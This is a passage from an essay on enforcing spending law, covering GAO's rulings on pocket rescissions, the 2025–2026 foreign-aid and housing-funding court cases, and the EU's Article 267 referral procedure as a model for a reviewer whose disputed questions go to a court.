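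GAO also depends on the executive for information. When it examined the agency that funds museums and libraries, the agency did not reply to GAO's request for facts and legal views, so GAO asked again and then relied on public evidence. In its decision on disaster relief, GAO promised to update its ruling if a court made relevant findings of fact. A reviewer should defer to a court's findings in this way, since a court can compel testimony.

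The Comptroller General can ask a federal court to order the money released. Gene Dodaro, who then held the post, told Congress in February 2025 that he had to prepare carefully because "when I go there, I want to win", according to MeriTalk's *GAO flags ICA violations, remains undecided on lawsuits*. GAO does not appear to have sued by early December 2026. By then, House Republicans had advanced a bill to cut GAO's budget by about $500 million and forbid it to sue, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025).

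### What the courts did

The administration found a way to make the 45-day rule almost useless. On 28 August 2025, President Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were over. No president had used this manoeuvre, called a pocket rescission, for nearly fifty years, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. GAO considers it illegal, but the White House argues that it is legal because the Act does not expressly forbid it.

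Aid organisations had already gone to court, and the judges disagreed about whether they were allowed to:

| Date in 2025 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | Appeals court | Rules against the organisations, partly because the Act leaves such lawsuits to GAO |
| 28 August | Appeals court | Deletes the passage saying that the Act rules out their claim under administrative law |
| 3 September | District court | Orders the administration to follow Congress's spending decisions |
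| 5 September | Appeals court | Refuses to suspend that order |
| 26 September | Supreme Court | Lets the administration withhold $4 billion |

The deletion, which appears in the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council, et al. v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), allowed the district judge, Amir Ali, to consider the claim. He found "no justification to displace the bedrock expectation that Congress's appropriations must be followed", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Loses Latest Legal Round Over Billions in Foreign Aid*.

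The Supreme Court thought the administration had made a sufficient case that the Act barred the lawsuit, and that the harm to foreign policy seemed to outweigh the harm to the organisations. It added that this was not a final ruling on the merits, but that hardly mattered for the money, which expired four days later. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, describes the decision in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) as allowing pocket rescissions. A year later, Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* reported that the Court had still not directly decided whether pocket rescissions were legal.

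On 25 September 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year, Trump tried the same method on $810 million of mostly domestic spending. Four days later, GAO again called such withholding unlawful in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a letter to congressional leaders. GAO could not have sued in time, because the Act requires the Comptroller General to explain a planned lawsuit to Congress and then wait until Congress has been in session for 25 days.

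Ten housing organisations sued the government over $56 million for advice to home buyers and people facing foreclosure. On the night the money was due to expire, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline without deciding who was right. Miller, in *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*, reports that she was reluctant to make the government commit the money before hearing its full case, but equally reluctant to let the organisations lose it through "allegedly unconstitutional actions". The government replied that a court cannot override a deadline set by Congress. Public Radio East's *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (2026) reported on 30 November that the money was still available and that the judge had heard arguments but not ruled. Some housing agencies had already reduced staff and opening hours because of the delay.

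Cobb's temporary order helped these organisations more than GAO's legal opinion did, although GAO had answered the legal question. But her order covered only about 7 per cent of the $810 million. GAO's opinions are still useful because Congress can respond to them and plaintiffs can cite them. One Democratic congressman has proposed requiring the White House to release money at least 90 days before it expires.

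A gate could have made GAO's ruling more effective. The White House budget office withheld the money in 2026 by sending a formal letter that changed when agencies could spend it. A payment system that required outside approval for such letters could have rejected this one and left the money available. Officials would still have had to award the grants, since a gate can't award them.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether GAO is equipped to oversee the executive's use of AI. More technical staff would not settle a disagreement between an institution and its reviewer. The law would also have to name a final judge, specify who may bring a case, and keep the disputed act from taking effect until the judge rules. Without those rules, an institution that disagrees with its reviewer can wait for the deadline to pass.

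### Referring a question to a court

The European Union has a well-tested way to get a final answer on a point of law without moving the whole case to another court. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national court that is unsure what EU law means, or whether an EU measure is valid, can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice. The Court answers the question, and the national court applies the answer to the facts and decides the case.

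Lower courts can usually choose whether to ask the EU Court of Justice, but a court whose decision nobody can appeal normally must. It need not ask if the question is irrelevant, the Court has already answered it, or there is no reasonable doubt about the answer. Since *Foto-Frost* (1987), no national court, lower or final, may declare an EU measure invalid on its own, because courts in different countries could otherwise apply different versions of the same law.

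A reviewer could use the same division of labour. It would ask the constitutional court whether parliamentary immunity covers bank accounts, then apply the answer to each of the forty legislators. An AI reviewer should be allowed to skip the question only if it identifies an earlier ruling that settles the point. Its own confidence should not be enough, because AI models can be confidently wrong about disputed law.

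The European procedure is slow. According to the Court's annual statistics, an ordinary reference took about 17 months on average in 2024, about the same as in the two previous years. An urgent procedure, used for matters such as detention and child custody, usually takes a few months. To reduce the Court's workload, the EU began in October 2024 to send most references in six technical areas, including value added tax and air passenger compensation, to the lower General Court. A constitutional court could similarly leave routine questions about the ministry's powers to a lower court.

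Because of these delays, the order's interim status often matters more than the final answer. In *Factortame* (1990), Spanish fishing companies challenged a British law that kept their boats out of British waters. English law did not allow judges to suspend an Act of Parliament while the case continued. The Court of Justice held that a national court must set aside that kind of rule if it is the only thing preventing the court from temporarily protecting rights under EU law. The reviewer needs the same power to keep the order frozen while it waits for an answer. Urgent orders can go to the duty judge for a provisional ruling.

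Referral also fails if the body that asked the question rejects the answer. In July 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asked the European Union's Court of Justice whether the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds. The Court of Justice replied in December 2018 that the bank had not. In May 2020 the German court declared that this answer exceeded the Court of Justice's own powers and was not binding on the German court. The German court also demanded evidence that the bank had properly weighed the programme's economic effects. The immediate dispute ended when the bank supplied documents that satisfied the German government and parliament, but the two courts never agreed on which of them had final authority. The law creating a reviewer should therefore state that the court's answer binds the reviewer, and the gate should receive that answer directly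 from the court.
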